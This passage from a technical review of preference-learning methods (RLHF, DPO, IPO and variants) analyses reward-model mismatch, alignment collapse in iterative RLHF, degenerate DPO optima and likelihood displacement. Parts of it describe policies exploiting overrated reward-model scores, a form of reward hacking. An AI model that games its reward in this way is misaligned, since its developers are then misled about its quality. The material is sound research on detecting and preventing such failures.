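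The remaining 4 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds. The comparison also lacks a run that refits the reward model with equal weights, which would show whether the weights matter. When Ackermann and colleagues varied the flattening power from 0.001 to 0.03, the win rate ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend.

Their small illustrative experiment is better evidence for the mechanism. The policy chose points on a plane, the true reward was a bumpy surface, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too few to represent that surface. With ordinary PPO, the true reward rose and then fell as the reward model became less accurate on the policy's choices. Refitting the reward model with unflattened weights every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the best possible within three rounds. So the correction works when the reward model is misspecified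 by design and the weights are manageable, but the language-model results are due more to the moving reference.

DPO has no reward model to query, but it also learns from responses that its policy has moved away from. The section on fixed preference data covers the consequences. A variant, weighted preference optimization (WPO), gives more weight to pairs that are likely under the current policy. It uses the policy's probability without dividing by the SFT model's, so the correction is exact only if the SFT model gives every response the same probability. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests, WPO beat DPO in three of the six settings.

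### New labels for new responses

Human comparisons of the current policy's responses would address the mismatch directly. In the length example, labels for responses around 300 tokens would immediately show that shorter ones are better. But collecting labels costs money, and training has to wait for the annotators. Even so, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) write in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that leading training pipelines have shifted to iterative RLHF, which periodically retrains the reward model on new comparisons of the policy's output.

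Cheap substitutes for those labels have a mixed record. Ackermann and colleagues tested RLP-SPG, a method that samples ten responses to each prompt and groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group has at least four members, the method labels a response from that group as preferred to one from another group. Retraining the reward model on these labels lowered the win rate on summarisation from 62.9% to 57.1% with Pythia 1B and from 80.5% to 72.8% with Qwen. On the chat task, it helped one model slightly and hurt the other. Agreement among a model's own responses is a doubtful sign of quality in open-ended writing, and the retrained reward model may simply learn what the policy already tends to write.

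Wu and Choudhury's method needs no labels for the new text. While the reward model learns from the old comparisons, a second network learns to distinguish old text from new using the reward model's internal representations, and the reward model also learns to make the representations of old and new text indistinguishable. On the student essays, this raised the correlation from 0.52 to 0.58, closing less than a fifth of the gap to a reward model trained on essays. The new text in these tests came from a fixed domain, not from a policy that keeps changing.

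### Learning the reward and the policy together

A more thorough solution is to stop treating reward modelling as a step that finishes before RL starts. Li and colleagues, whose single-stage method section 1 introduced, call it alignment with integrated human feedback (AIHF). It poses two problems, one inside the other:

$$\max_{\phi}\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}\big[\log\pi_{\phi}(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_{\phi}(x,y_w)-r_{\phi}(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

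$$\text{where}\quad \pi_{\phi}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_{\phi}(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The inner problem is the usual RL objective, and its solution, π_φ, is the best policy for a given reward model. The outer problem is to choose the reward model, using an objective with two terms. The first, weighted by w, favours reward models for which π_φ gives high probability to demonstrations, which are human-written or otherwise high-quality responses. The second is ordinary reward modelling on a fixed set of comparisons.

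The first term is the one that deals with mismatch. Its gradient is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}\big[\nabla_{\phi}\,r_{\phi}(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\phi}}\big[\nabla_{\phi}\,r_{\phi}(x,y)\big]$$

Each reward update raises the scores of demonstrations and lowers the scores of the policy's own responses, so the reward model keeps training on the policy's current responses. When the reward is a linear function of response length, the gradient with respect to the slope is the average length of the demonstrations minus that of the policy's responses. If demonstrations average 200 tokens and the policy's responses average 300, the gradient is −100 and the slope falls. The algorithm alternates between a round of RL and a reward update. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it approaches a stationary point.

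If w is zero, the outer problem no longer involves the policy, and AIHF reduces to reward modelling followed by RL. All the protection against mismatch therefore comes from the demonstrations and is limited by their quality. The first term lowers the scores of the policy's responses even when they are better than the demonstrations.

Li and colleagues tested for mismatch on film reviews, using 1,000 comparisons, 1,000 demonstrations and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They scored each final policy's responses with both its own reward model and the classifier. The two sets of scores had similar distributions under AIHF and quite different ones under RLHF. This result is encouraging but indirect, because two scorers can produce the same distribution while ranking the responses differently.

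AIHF also scored higher than RLHF and DPO on dialogue. With a 1-billion-parameter model, 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, AIHF averaged 1.17 when scored by a separate reward model, compared with 0.71 for RLHF and 0.46 for DPO. With 10,000 comparisons, RLHF rose to 0.90 and AIHF only to 1.19.

Some of that advantage may come from how AIHF pools demonstrations and comparisons, rather than from how it handles mismatch. Suppose two responses are equally good, 100 demonstrations divide evenly between them, and ten comparisons happen to favour the first by six to four. With β = 1, RLHF gives the first response a probability of 60%, because its reward model is fitted only to the noisy comparisons. AIHF weights the two sources by their size and gives it 51%.

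The results with a 7-billion-parameter model also suggest that pooling matters. Li and colleagues lacked the hardware to run PPO at that size, so they used an online form of DPO for the inner problem. AIHF averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for DPO and 64.3% for DPO with an added term for demonstrations. Adding that term therefore achieved most of the gain over DPO without a separate reward model.

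AIHF's comparisons stay fixed throughout. *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which the policy also generates the responses to be compared. The reward model minimises its prediction error on pairs generated by π_φ, the policy optimised against that reward model, so changing the reward parameters φ changes both the predictions and the data.

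This makes the gradient hard to compute, because it has to include how a fully trained policy would respond to a small change in the reward model. Gaur and colleagues replace that quantity with a comparison of two policies. One is optimal for the current reward, and the other for the current reward plus a small multiple σ of the reward model's own objective. The difference between the two policies' expected-reward gradients, divided by σ, stands in for the missing derivative. (SAIL, which a later section covers, avoids the problem by using DPO's formula for the reward in terms of the policy.)

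The paper proves that its algorithm comes within ε of the optimum using a number of samples that grows as ε^(−7/2), so halving the error takes about 11 times as many samples. The contribution is mainly theoretical, as the paper acknowledges. One drawback of the objective is that a reward model can reduce its prediction error by steering the policy towards responses that are easy to rank, whether or not they are good.

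### When retraining makes things worse

Iterative RLHF has the same feedback between policy and data, but training usually doesn't account for it. Each round trains the policy against a fixed reward model, then trains the reward model on the new responses as if they were a fixed dataset.

Accurate new labels are not enough if the policy moves too far between refits, as the length example shows. Suppose that in each round developers fit the straight line to the latest responses only, and RL then changes the average length by 400 times the slope. Starting from 100 tokens, the slope of 0.5 raises the average to 300. The new slope of −0.5 brings it back to 100, and the cycle repeats forever. If RL changes the length by only 100 times the slope, the average goes from 100 to 150, 175 and 187.5, and approaches the best length of 200.

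Gauthier and colleagues describe a similar process in general terms. A reward model's score is the true quality plus an error, and RL raises both because it optimizes only their sum. The policy therefore moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. Retraining the reward model may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other overrated responses. They call the resulting failure alignment collapse.

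Their remedy starts from the observation that the policy's responses become the reward model's next training data. A policy trained with this in mind would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_{\phi}(x,y)+\big\langle g,\ I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

where I(x, y) is the shift in the reward model's parameters caused by training on this response, and g is the direction in parameter space that most increases the policy's average reward. Standard training drops the second term. Computing it exactly is impractical for large models, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify it. When the reward model learns from quality scores U, the simplified term is

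$$-\big(r_{\phi}(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_{\phi}r_{\phi}(x,y)\big\|^2$$

which penalises overrated responses and favours underrated ones.

The simplification matters to the argument because the exact term favours any response that would raise the policy's average score after retraining, including one that leads the reward model to overrate other responses. A policy that accounts for retraining is therefore not automatically better aligned. The simplified term counts only a response's effect on its own score, where training on an accurate label can only help.

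In a simulation with a small reward model, standard iterative training first approached the best policy and then drifted away, while training with the simplified term converged to it. Enlarging the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated this drift in the standard method. Keeping all past data also brought the standard method's policy close to the optimum, but keeping only the latest 500 samples did not reliably help. Both results are consistent with Ackermann and colleagues' premise that mismatch does lasting harm when the reward model is too simple for the true reward. They also suggest that using a large reward model and keeping all old comparisons is a simpler precaution than adopting a new training objective.

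The evidence from language models is thin. Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds with one seed, updating only the last layer of the reward model. They replaced human judgement with the probability that a frozen copy of the original Llama model gave each response. Another model compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the simplified correction beat standard iterative training 63% of the time, but it needs the true preferences while choosing responses. A version that estimates the error from successive reward models won 55% of the time, with 374 ties.

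The experiment did not compare these models with the original Llama model or with one trained against a fixed reward model, so it shows that the correction improved the answers, but not that ordinary retraining had made them worse. All three trained models scored about 49% on a broad test of knowledge, so the correction did not noticeably lower performance there.

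## What preference losses converge to

Step 4 of the argument for single-stage training is that DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF by supervised learning on the comparisons. This is true in section 1's two-response example. The general result requires the Bradley–Terry preferences and flexible policy mentioned in section 1, as well as enough labels to show how often each response wins and comparisons that cover every response the policy might give.

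If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, RLHF and DPO can still converge to the same policy, with the same error. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that the two methods share an optimal policy whenever the reward-modelling loss has a finite minimum, whatever people's preferences are. A policy's DPO loss equals the reward-modelling loss of its implied reward (s_π in section 1), so the same rewards minimise both.

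*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses how large that mistake is. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. If annotators prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time each, both preferences have log-odds of about 1, so they should prefer A to C with log-odds of about 2, which is 88%. If they prefer A to C only 73% of the time, their ordering is still consistent, but no set of rewards reproduces all three figures. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C. Wills and colleagues prove, for bounded scores and preferences, that a larger model cannot remove this error. A separate reward model has the same limit, so the error is no reason to prefer RLHF to DPO.

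Gaps in the preference data affect DPO and RL differently. Suppose annotators compare A with B but never see C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97. A reward model isn't trained on comparisons with C either, but it still gives C a score, possibly an inaccurate one, so the RL objective has a single optimum.

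### When one response always wins

If annotators always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model needs an infinite reward difference to match that preference. Let m be the implied reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss on such a pair is log(1 + e^(−m)). It starts at 0.69, when m is 0, and falls to 0.31 when m is 1 and 0.0067 when m is 5. It approaches zero only as m goes to infinity, so the optimal policy never gives the rejected response.

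Raising β does not change this. If the reference model gives the better response a probability of 0.2 and β is 1, a gap of 5 raises the probability to 0.97. If β is 5, the same gap raises it only to 0.40, and reaching 0.97 takes a gap of 25. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) concludes that β can slow the optimiser's approach to the degenerate solution but cannot change where it ends up. The speed still matters in practice, because the gradient at a gap of 25 is about 10⁻¹¹ of its maximum, so no real run would get that far.

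Unanimous labels are common even when people disagree. If 80% of annotators would prefer a response, three chosen at random will all prefer it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Many datasets have only one label per pair, which is always unanimous. When that label favours the worse response, the loss pushes the policy towards it without limit.

Fisch and colleagues prove that the implied reward gap grows without bound for every pair if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. They argue that these conditions are more realistic than they seem, because language models have far more parameters than there are comparisons. But a language model shares its parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can partly limit the gaps.

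Reward modelling uses the same loss, so a reward model trained to convergence would have infinite reward gaps too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted with finite gaps. The policy then has a finite target, and the KL penalty remains fully effective. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. Stopping DPO early limits the implied rewards, but the policy then learns less from pairs that needed more training.

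### Losses with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO as a remedy. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit. IPO maximises the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty still limits how far the model moves from the reference when labels are unanimous. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one always wins, IPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 if β is 1 and 0.99 if β is 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it 1 in both cases. In a simulation with three responses and 18,000 training steps, DPO converged to always giving the top response at every regularisation strength, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as regularisation increased.

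IPO's fixed target can also shrink the gap between two responses when more data support the preferred one. Suppose the data show that B beats A and that C beats B. IPO sets the same target gap for each pair, so C ends up two gaps above A. Fisch and colleagues show that adding a comparison in which C beats A reduces this distance to four-thirds of a gap, because IPO then applies the one-gap target to that pair as well.

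IPO's optimum also depends on which responses the developers chose to compare, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes explicit. Suppose people prefer B to A and B to C 60% of the time, but prefer A to C 90% of the time. If 80% of the sampled responses are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, A wins 81% of its comparisons on average and B wins 59%, so IPO favours A. If only 10% are C, A wins 49.5% and B wins 55.5%, so IPO favours B. Sampling can also shift DPO's optimum when preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, as they do here, but it shifts IPO's even when preferences fit that model.

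Fisch and colleagues propose another method, which they call reward distillation. They train a separate reward model, then use a squared-error loss to fit the policy so that its implied reward gaps match the reward model's. Because the target gaps are finite, the policy has a finite optimum. The method reintroduces a reward model but still avoids RL.

They tested distillation on summarisation, choosing 30,000 training pairs so that the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. The distilled policies beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less, which was the harder setting because the reward model used for evaluation gave long summaries higher scores. The difference was small on a dialogue dataset without an added bias, where the best distilled policy, trained with five reward models, beat the SFT model in 65.8% of comparisons, compared with 64.2% for DPO.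 Degenerate optima therefore seem to have done little damage in an ordinary DPO run with β chosen on validation data.

### A claimed condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that step 4 fails for another reason. According to their theorem, the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

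$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\;>\;-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

RLHF's optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one only when the difference in their rewards outweighs any bias the reference model has toward the rejected response.

The two-response example can test the theorem. If the reference model gives the better response a probability of 0.2 and the worse one 0.8, with a reward difference of 1 and β = 1, the left side is log 0.25, or −1.39, and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. The RLHF optimum weights the better response by 0.2 × e = 0.54 and the worse one by 0.8, which gives probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, so the worse response is still more likely.

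With unlimited Bradley–Terry data, annotators pick the better response 73.1% of the time, and the average DPO loss is

$$L(m)=-0.731\,\log\sigma(m)-0.269\,\log\sigma(-m),\qquad L'(m)=\sigma(m)-0.731$$

The derivative is zero when m = 1. The policy's log-ratio between the two responses is then −1.39 + 1 = −0.39, which again gives probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. DPO's minimiser is the same policy as RLHF's, even though the condition fails. Wills and colleagues show more generally that the best possible gap is always the log-odds of the preference, which here is log(0.731/0.269) = 1. The "only if" half of the theorem is therefore wrong for unlimited Bradley–Terry data.

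Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum, raise the better response's probability slightly and find that the DPO loss falls. The error is that they include only comparisons that the better response wins. Raising m from 1 to 1.2 cuts the loss on those comparisons from 0.313 to 0.263, but it raises the loss on the other 27% from 1.313 to 1.463, and the average rises from 0.582 to 0.586. The "if" half of the proof does use Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the two halves assume different data.

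If every label favoured the better response, DPO would push that response's probability towards 1, while the RLHF optimum for the true reward would stay below 1. They differ because RLHF is given the true reward and DPO only the labels. The reference model's ranking does not cause the difference, which would occur whether or not the condition held. For example, a reference model that gives the better response a probability of 0.8 easily meets the condition, but the RLHF optimum is 0.92 and DPO still moves towards 1. A reward model fitted to the same unanimous labels would also diverge, with the reward gap between the two responses growing without limit.

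Yang and colleagues are right that a policy can be optimal under the RLHF objective and still assign a higher probability to the worse response than to the better one. DPO has the same problem when it reaches the same optimum. Developers who want the better response to be more likely than the worse one need a lower β, a better reference model or a different objective.

### Weak gradients on pairs the reference model misranks

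The reference model's ranking also affects how quickly DPO learns. DPO weights each label's gradient by σ(−m). This weight starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β is 1, the reference model's log-ratio between the preferred and rejected responses is −3, and the policy has raised it to −1. The weight has fallen to 0.12, although the policy still assigns the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one.

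The policy still moves in this region, but slowly. If small gradient steps could adjust the log-ratio directly and every label favoured the same response, the last third of the way from −3 to 0 would take 62% of the steps. A run of one or two passes through the data could easily end before the log-ratio reaches 0.

Small weights do no harm when the policy is already at the optimum. In this example, it is at the optimum if the true reward difference is 2, which means annotators choose the better response 88% of the time. The 88% of labels that favour the better response each have a weight of 0.12 and the other 12% each have a weight of 0.88, so their contributions to the gradient cancel. The slowdown does harm only when annotators choose the better response more than 88% of the time.

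Such pairs are common. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in a standard dataset violated their condition with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1. The rewards had little effect on that figure, because they shifted the log-ratio by only 0.20 on average, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47. The figure is therefore close to the share of pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. Yuan and colleagues found about 45% even with a reference model that had already been through preference training. Length may explain part of this, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens and longer responses tend to have lower totals. A reference model can therefore give a long response a lower probability than a short one without favouring the short one's content.

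Yuan and colleagues' fix, HyPO, replaces the reference model's log-ratio with zero whenever it is negative. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two chat benchmarks. The change also moves the optimum. When the reference model gives the better response a probability of 0.2 and the worse one 0.8, HyPO's minimiser on unlimited data gives the better response 0.73 instead of 0.40. RLHF would reach 0.73 only if the reference model had no preference between the two. HyPO's gains may therefore come from weakening the reference model's influence, as well as from faster learning.

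Yang and colleagues' own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), requires a larger gap for every pair, by an amount that depends on the reference model's probabilities. To test it, they made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 15% to 17% for DPO and 24% to 28% for CPO. With the original reference model and an earlier judge, the win rates were much closer, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for CPO. This fits the weak-gradient account, but the damaged reference model was also the starting policy, so DPO also had to recover from a worse start.

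The evidence on clipping conflicts. Yang and colleagues tried the same clipping rule as HyPO and got 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. They did not include DPO in that comparison, so it is unclear whether clipping helped in their setup.

### When the policy or the reward model is too simple

Step 4 also assumes that the policy can represent the optimum. An example with three responses shows what happens when it cannot. The true rewards of A, B and C are 0, −1 and 3, the reference model gives them equal probability, and β is 0.25. Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and supply unlimited labels, but 90% of the comparisons are between A and B, with 5% for each of the other pairs. The restricted model has only one parameter, t, and scores A, B and C as 0, t and 2t. The best fit to the comparisons is t ≈ −0.5, because A beats B in most of the data.

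If only the policy has this restriction, DPO fits it to the comparisons and ends up with a policy that outputs A 87% of the time and C only 2%. RLHF first learns the true rewards, then finds the policy with the highest reward net of the penalty, which outputs C more than 99.9% of the time. If only the reward model has the restriction, RLHF learns rewards of 0, −0.5 and −1, and its policy outputs A 87% of the time. DPO, with an unrestricted policy, then recovers the true rewards and nearly always outputs C.

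RLHF therefore does better when the policy is the weak component, and DPO does better when the reward model is the weak one. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also finds that the better method depends on the kind of misspecification, and supports this with experiments on small language models. If both components have the same restriction, as in this example, both methods mostly produce A.

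The amount of data matters too. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the methods for rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. With n comparisons, and leaving aside the cost of the KL penalty, the shortfall in true reward shrinks like

$$\text{RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

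Setting β near √(d_P/n) turns the second expression into √(d_P/n). A policy with four times as many parameters as the reward model then has about twice the shortfall, so RLHF needs less data when the reward is simpler than the policy. This advantage is hard to predict for language models because the policy and reward model are often similar in size.

When the true reward is not linear, Nika and colleagues find that RLHF keeps a constant error that more data cannot remove. DPO avoids this limit of the reward model but has an extra term, β KL(π_θ\*‖π\*), where π_θ\* is the best policy in the restricted class. This term equals the amount by which π_θ\* falls short of the optimum of the RL objective (section 1), so it is small only if the class contains a nearly optimal policy. Nika and colleagues argue that developers can shrink the term by tuning β, but this is too optimistic in general because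 π\* changes with β.

### What a falling loss shows

Nika and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, gradient descent on DPO's loss approaches the minimum exponentially fast. They prove the same kind of rate for RLHF with a version of the policy gradient, so their results do not show a clear convergence advantage for DPO.

Wills and colleagues define a policy's accuracy as the share of comparisons in which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. They show that if the loss on new comparisons is ε above the lowest possible value, this accuracy is at most √(2ε) below its maximum. For example, an excess loss of 0.005 lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

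This kind of accuracy is a poor predictor of what the policy will write. In the example with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, the policy that minimises DPO's loss has the highest possible accuracy but still produces the worse response more often than the better one. Both responses in a pair can also become less likely while their ratio improves. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that, after DPO training, ranking two responses by implied reward agrees with ranking them by probability only about half the time.

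The guarantee also applies to new comparisons, whereas developers usually watch the training loss. If annotators choose the better response 73% of the time, the average loss on new comparisons starts at 0.69 and cannot fall below 0.58. A training loss of 0.1 on such data means that the policy has memorised individual labels, including the 27% that favour the worse response. The training curve can look smooth while this happens, but the loss on held-out comparisons would rise as the policy becomes overconfident.

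A smoothly falling DPO loss is thus evidence that the optimiser is working, but not that the policy is approaching a good one or even converging. The same applies to PPO, as section 2 showed with the Chinese chat model. With either method, developers have to judge the policy by the responses it generates.

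## Drift and missing coverage in training on fixed preference data

Methods such as DPO can drift, contrary to the argument for single-stage training, even though DPO's derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty. That penalty is an average over everything the policy might write, whereas the DPO loss, as section 6 explained, depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in each recorded pair. In RL the policy generates its own responses during training, so a response that has become far too likely soon appears in a batch and incurs the penalty.

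### An answer that nobody compared

Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The dataset holds one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. If a policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, its DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when b is 0, for any positive a. The sensible policy, with probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, therefore has the same loss as one with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. The second policy gives the third response 90% of the time, even though no annotator saw that response and the reference model never produces it. RLHF cannot produce this policy because its optimum, π\*, multiplies each reference probability by a finite number, so the third response's probability stays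 at zero.

Xu and colleagues use this example to complete a proof that the policies RLHF can reach are a proper subset of those DPO can reach. They first prove that any policy RLHF can produce, by fitting a reward model and optimising perfectly against it, also minimises the DPO loss. The three-response policy also minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF cannot reach it. In principle, then, DPO can end at any policy that RLHF could reach by exploiting a faulty reward model.

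Fitting the one-sided label requires an infinite reward gap, but the problem also arises with finite gaps, as in section 6's example. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that even a nearly perfect fit allows such a policy. If β is 0.1 and DPO's implied rewards for the first two responses are both 0.05 too low, each of the two has e^(−0.5), or 61%, of its probability under the optimal policy, and the third response can take the other 39%. The reward gap between the first two is still correct, so the DPO loss is no higher than at the optimum.

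A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so RLHF does not strictly rule out the bad policy that DPO's loss allows. If the reference model gives the third response a probability of one in a million, the policy with 0.1, 0 and 0.9 still has a DPO loss of zero, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 12 nats instead of infinite. RLHF could also produce this policy, but only if the reward model made a large error and scored the unseen response higher than the preferred one by 15.3β, which is 1.5 points if β is 0.1 and 7.7 if β is 0.5. If all the reward model's scores lay within a range of 1 and β were 0.1, the third response could reach at most about 2%.

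Training also does not necessarily end at a given minimum of the loss. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response. Each gradient step raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the unseen one's unchanged. If the preferred and rejected responses start with probabilities of almost 0.5 each, the unseen response only becomes less likely, and the probabilities of the preferred, rejected and unseen responses approach 1, 0 and 0. An unseen response can temporarily gain probability if the rejected response starts out more likely than the preferred one. For example, if the three probabilities start at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the unseen response's probability peaks at 0.15 and then declines.

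A language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so an update meant for one response changes others. Xu and colleagues tested this with a small neural network, eight prompts and eight responses, and comparisons that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored unseen responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports a similar test, in which a recurrent network learned from one comparison between two short sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related loss that drops to zero once the gap reaches a set margin) all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Gradient training can therefore find solutions that favor unseen responses when responses share parameters, though results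 from such small networks do not show how large the effect would be in a language model.

### How preferred responses lose probability

In the recurrent network, the preferred sequence became less likely along with the rejected one. The same often happens in language models: training reduces the loss, but the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

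The gradient explains how this can happen even with one prompt and one-token answers. The network turns the prompt into a vector h, and each token z has its own vector W_z. The token's score is the inner product of the two, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The DPO loss depends on the difference between two scores, (W₊ − W₋)·h, so a gradient step moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋. The score of any token z then changes in proportion to

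$$W_z\cdot(W_{+}-W_{-})$$

For the preferred token this is ‖W₊‖² − W₊·W₋, which is small or negative when the two tokens have similar vectors. A token whose vector has a larger dot product with W₊ − W₋ gains more than the preferred token does.

Suppose each vector is a single number, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases h, because −1 − (−2) is positive, but increasing h raises the score of "Yes" most. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, an increase of 2 in h changes them to about 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76. "No" is now 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the loss has fallen, but the model now usually answers "Yes". Training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which makes the preferred token more likely, so displacement is not inevitable.

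Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They asked each model whether it agreed with a statement and trained it with DPO on that single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|
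| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The largest drop, in the last row, does the least harm, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to the damage. Displacement occurred in these runs with just one example and one token, and it also occurred without SFT, although earlier work had blamed it on limited model capacity, SFT, or having many examples and tokens.

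For longer responses, similarity between the hidden vectors matters too. Let H₊ and H₋ be the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the preferred and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues' similarity score, called CHES, is

$$H_{+}\cdot H_{-}-\lVert H_{+}\rVert^{2}$$

They ranked the pairs in a standard preference dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance did not predict displacement in this test, although Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that displacement comes from pairs that differ by only a few edits.

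Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *3D-Properties*. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, π₊ and π₋, and find that the gradient for the rejected response is π₊/π₋ times as large as the gradient for the preferred one. If π₊ is 0.1 and π₋ is 0.001, the ratio is 100. They conclude that DPO increasingly just lowers the probability of rejected responses, and that the lost probability spreads over unseen text. They also argue that reward models avoid this because their gradients for the two responses are equal in size.

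The comparison is misleading because it takes DPO's gradient with respect to probabilities and the reward model's with respect to scores. DPO's gradients are also equal and opposite when taken with respect to its implied rewards or to log-probabilities. A network's output layer produces scores, and converting them to probabilities cancels the factor of 100. The imbalance therefore does not distinguish DPO from reward modelling. Shared parameters, as in Razin and colleagues' analysis, better explain why the preferred response's probability falls.

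Yan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on preference pairs for mathematics problems and had GPT-4 mark its answers. The share of answers given full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1% when the model had written both responses in each pair, and fell to 26.8% when it had written neither. The rejected responses lost probability most slowly when the model had written both. With a 33-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with the model's own responses and to 46.6% with responses it had not written.

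### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Training a model on its own responses does not always prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses per unsafe prompt, then trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals. The models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, similar in meaning like "No" and "Never", and a separate reward model ranked them.

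On the training prompts, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell similarly on new prompts. The training had no competing helpfulness goal that could explain the fall. Refusals also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of harmful answers.

The usual remedy is to add an SFT loss on the preferred response, so that training rewards its absolute probability as well as its lead over the rejected response. In Xu and colleagues' example, this term is −log 0.1, or 2.3, for the policy that gives the preferred response a tenth of the time, and zero for the one that always gives it. Adding an SFT loss prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusals further. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more lowered refusals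 again. Filtering therefore means discarding most of the data, so it is suitable only if a few clear contrasts are enough to teach the behaviour.

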